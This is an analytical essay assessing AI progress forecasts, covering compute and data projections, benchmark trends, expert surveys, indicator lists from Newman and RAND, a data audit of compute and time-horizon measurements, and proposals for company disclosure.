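With Epoch AI's growth rates, Davidson's version of the model predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work as well as people can, in 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this matches current opinion. The match is encouraging, but current opinion could also be wrong, and the link between effective compute and AGI remains untested. In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040, mostly because she had rethought that link. She had decided that AI would need to automate only most AI research, rather than most of science, because the automated research could then produce the remaining capabilities.

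### Running out of text, and scaling to 2030

In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI projected that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026. Their 2024 version projected that training sets would match the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. By then they had learned that filtered web pages work well for training and that developers can train on the same text several times. The first forecast was therefore wrong about the input, the supply of training text, because it counted too little of the web as usable.

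The second forecast is harder to judge because the leading closed developers don't publish how much data they train on. Alibaba did disclose that it trained Qwen 3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, about an eighth of the estimated 300 trillion available. The link between the supply of text and AI progress has also proved weaker than many readers of these forecasts assumed. Progress didn't slow as good text became scarcer, because developers turned to reinforcement learning.

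In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether scaling could continue to 2030, considering four possible limits: electric power, chips, data and delays in passing signals between chips. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by then. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run should have reached about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by July 2025, a little over two years after GPT-4's release. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, used about that much. The input forecast was therefore on schedule in mid-2025, but there is little public evidence for checking it further.

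Epoch AI forecast how large training runs could feasibly become, and only suggested that runs of that size might bring an advance as great as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. A forecast of capability based on the size of training runs would have been wrong about GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute.

An input can also lead forecasters to expect too much. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes two earlier reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025. Developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and they were getting larger training runs to work. One possible result was a time horizon of eight hours by GPT-5's release. The expansion happened, but when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 its horizon was a little over two hours, and the forecast looked badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, which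 made the forecast look half a year early.

### Benchmark trends and expert panels

Forecasters who worked from benchmarks made errors in both directions too. In December 2024 Cotra predicted scores for the end of 2025, and she reports in Planned Obsolescence that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath's original three tiers, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after her prediction. She forecast revenue of $17 billion for the leading developers, far below the actual figure of about $30.5 billion. Part of that error may have come from her starting figure of $4.5 billion, which may have been too low. A friend of hers found a figure of $6.4 billion, from which Cotra's growth rate would have given about $24 billion.

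Cotra's prediction of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index for the end of 2026 looks close. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and growth of 14 points a year would bring that to just under 170. She soon decided that her forecast of a 24-hour time horizon was too low. In March she guessed that the real figure would pass 100 hours by December, which is too long for METR's tests to confirm.

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Its follow-up, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* (2026), found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18. The project's forecasters now combine inputs with measures of capability. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), their original model used METR's time horizons to set the effective compute needed for an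 "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The update adds evidence from revenue and from how much AI speeds up programmers.

Expert surveys are harder to grade because most of the dates lie far ahead. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report how median dates changed between two surveys a year apart. The date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Full automation also requires firms to adopt the machines, but that alone doesn't seem enough to explain the 69-year gap between the two dates in the later survey. Sarma and colleagues note that rewording a question can move the answer by 10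 to 15 years. On questions about the nearer future, forecasters have sometimes underestimated progress. In 2022, models clearly beat forecasts made a year earlier on two of four benchmarks, mostly because developers applied known methods with far more compute.

This record supports trusting forecasts of spending, chip prices and the size of training runs a few years ahead. It doesn't show whether inputs predict capability better than benchmark trends do, because nobody has used both methods to answer the same questions in advance. The compute-based forecast by Whitfill and colleagues could provide such a comparison, but the slowdown it depends on hasn't happened yet.

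### Newman's indicators and RAND's

In early 2025 the software entrepreneur Steve Newman published *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a list of signs that would distinguish fast AI progress from slow. He defined AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. Even in his fast scenario, AGI could hardly arrive before the end of 2028, while in his slow one AI would have had no drastic effect by 2035. He expected the fast scenario to bring major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. The table shows how the signs have turned out and which of RAND's indicators is closest to each.

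| Sign of fast progress | Position in late 2026 | Closest indicator in Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models keep improving and reach superhuman scores on very hard tests | Met in mathematics, but the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 44.7% in April | Novel reasoning |
| The gains extend to tasks without clear right answers | Partly met: strong results on GDPval, weak ones where METR tested judgment | None |
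| AI finds the information it needs outside the chat window | Partly met, mainly in programming | Economic usefulness |
| AI makes fewer silly mistakes and resists trickery | No clear public trend | None |
| People use agents for longer and longer tasks | Met in programming | Economic usefulness |
| Use spreads beyond early adopters | Partly met: about a quarter of US firms use AI, but few rely on it | Economic usefulness |
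| A larger model brings broad gains, preferably in 2025 | Probably met in 2026 by Claude Mythos Preview | Compute investment |
| Spending on data centres keeps multiplying | Met | Compute investment |
| A breakthrough as important as reasoning models arrives every year | Not visible from outside | None |

Progress has been faster than in Newman's slow scenario, but it falls short of "nearly all". AI today looks most like the middle of Newman's fast scenario, when it is superhuman at self-contained mathematics and coding problems but still limited elsewhere. Several of the signs measure current capability, so they can give early warning of AGI but not of the next model's abilities.

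Newman considered AI's acceleration of AI research the most important sign, and doubted that the public would be able to see it. He was largely right, since METR had to work inside Anthropic to estimate it. METR's result also separates his scenarios less clearly than he hoped. In the slow scenario, AI doubles researchers' speed, and METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled. But the timing differs from that scenario, since Anthropic reached this pace by late 2026. A further doubling would fit only the fast scenario.

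RAND's list has five indicators: novel reasoning, automation of AI research, economic usefulness, compute investment, and abilities relevant to national security. It links each one to a dispute among experts. Compute investment, for example, bears on whether larger training runs still bring worthwhile gains. But the list sets no deadlines and few thresholds, so nobody could grade it in two years, as one can with Newman's. Sarma and colleagues do suggest two triggers for reconsidering long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. They deliberately don't tie these triggers to automatic responses, since AI has passed many earlier thresholds without much change in policy.

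Sarma and colleagues also rate the robustness of the evidence, giving "High" to trends in compute and capital investment, "Medium" to scaling laws and "Low" to predictions of specific dates. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, so a "High" doesn't mean that the indicator predicts AGI. The general shift towards earlier dates is also rated "High", because surveys, prediction markets and models all moved the same way. That seems generous, as the same news about AI influences all three, and Sarma and colleagues themselves warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks.

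Neither list includes purchases of training data, the indicator that Depue's argument would put first.

### Seven systems with both measurements

Testing whether inputs predict capability requires measurements of both for the same models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, searched public records up to 12 August 2026 for these measurements. He selected 62 AI systems, 35 of which had open weights, meaning anyone could download them.

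| | Systems | Training-compute estimate | METR time horizon | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |

None of the closed models from 2026 in the audit's sample had a compute estimate. The audit is a single-author preprint, and the author chose the systems partly for their role in his planned analysis, so the proportions don't apply to all AI models. Still, the sample includes many of the best-known systems, and the gap is so large that it would probably appear in a moderately different selection too.

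A forecaster can fit a line relating compute to time horizon across seven systems but can't tell what caused the trend. Newer models tend to have more compute, better algorithms, more practice data and more time to think, so almost anything that increased over those years would fit the trend. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the models of 2026 got more capability from each unit of compute than those of 2024. If growth in compute slows, outsiders may not be able to tell whether growth in capability slowed with it. Leaving out the systems with missing compute figures doesn't solve the problem, because the companies that keep compute secret build most of the leading models.

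Changes to the tests also make forecasts harder to grade. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both its old and new task suites. A doubling of the horizon on the old suite corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so a forecast made on the old scale needs converting before it can be graded on the new one. Seven systems are too few for a precise conversion, and Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31. METR also supplied 52 of the 71 measurements in his record, so a mistake in its methods could affect most of the evidence.

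Part of the gap would be easy to fill by measuring the time horizons of the 35 open-weight systems, all of which have compute estimates. That would raise the number of systems with both measurements from seven to 42. Most of these models are less capable than the leading ones, and some were trained on closed models' answers, but they would allow a much better test than the present seven.

### Announcements, contracts and orders

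Companies have manipulated or obscured benchmark results. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, which the contributing mathematicians learned only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a public ranking and released a different one. Inputs are harder to fake than benchmark results, although it is easy to misread announcements about them.

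A company can announce a data centre long before it has a building permit. A one-gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, so a company that promises one for the end of 2028 should have broken ground by now. If satellite images show an empty field, forecasters should assume a later date than the company announced.

The same order can be counted several times in a total. Suppose a developer signs a $10 billion contract with a cloud company, which then orders $6 billion of servers from a manufacturer, which in turn orders $5 billion of chips from Nvidia. Adding up the three announcements gives $21 billion, but only $5 billion of chips will arrive. During a shortage, buyers may also place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one later. Epoch AI avoids most of these errors by counting chips on delivery, but this gives less advance warning.

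Companies rarely announce their contracts for training data. Outsiders are most likely to hear about purchases that vendors want to advertise, and those may not be typical.

Forecasts can also influence the inputs they describe. Gordon Moore said that his law about the growth in transistors per chip became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies expected to lose if they fell behind it. A forecast of rising AI investment can similarly attract investors. This makes spending easier to predict, but a run of correct spending forecasts is weak evidence that the money will produce more capable AI.

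### What companies would need to publish

Developers would need to publish each model's training compute, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately, and the compute they used for research while developing the model. Figures accurate to within a factor of two would be good enough for most purposes. Developers would also need to state how many practice tasks they had bought or made for each occupation, and when. Costa adds that test results should come with the exact version of the test, the tools the model could use and the amount of compute it was allowed, since any of these can change the score.

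With those records, forecasters could test whether data collection predicts AI progress. They would use the data that developers collected in the first half of a year to predict which occupations would see the most AI improvement over the following year, and register their predictions. Other forecasters would predict the same improvements from past benchmark scores. If data purchases and improvements had a correlation of 0.5, about 30 occupations would give an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would actually need more occupations than that, because skills such as using a spreadsheet help in many of them.

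No company wants to tell its rivals what it is buying. Publishing the figures a year late would reduce the commercial harm and still let forecasters grade past predictions, though it would give no early warning. Sarma and colleagues point out that a single company has little reason to disclose such figures if its competitors don't, and suggest an agreement arranged by the industry or a government. Following the example of METR's work at Anthropic, an outside group could also inspect several developers' records in confidence and publish how well purchases predicted later gains, without listing what anyone had bought.
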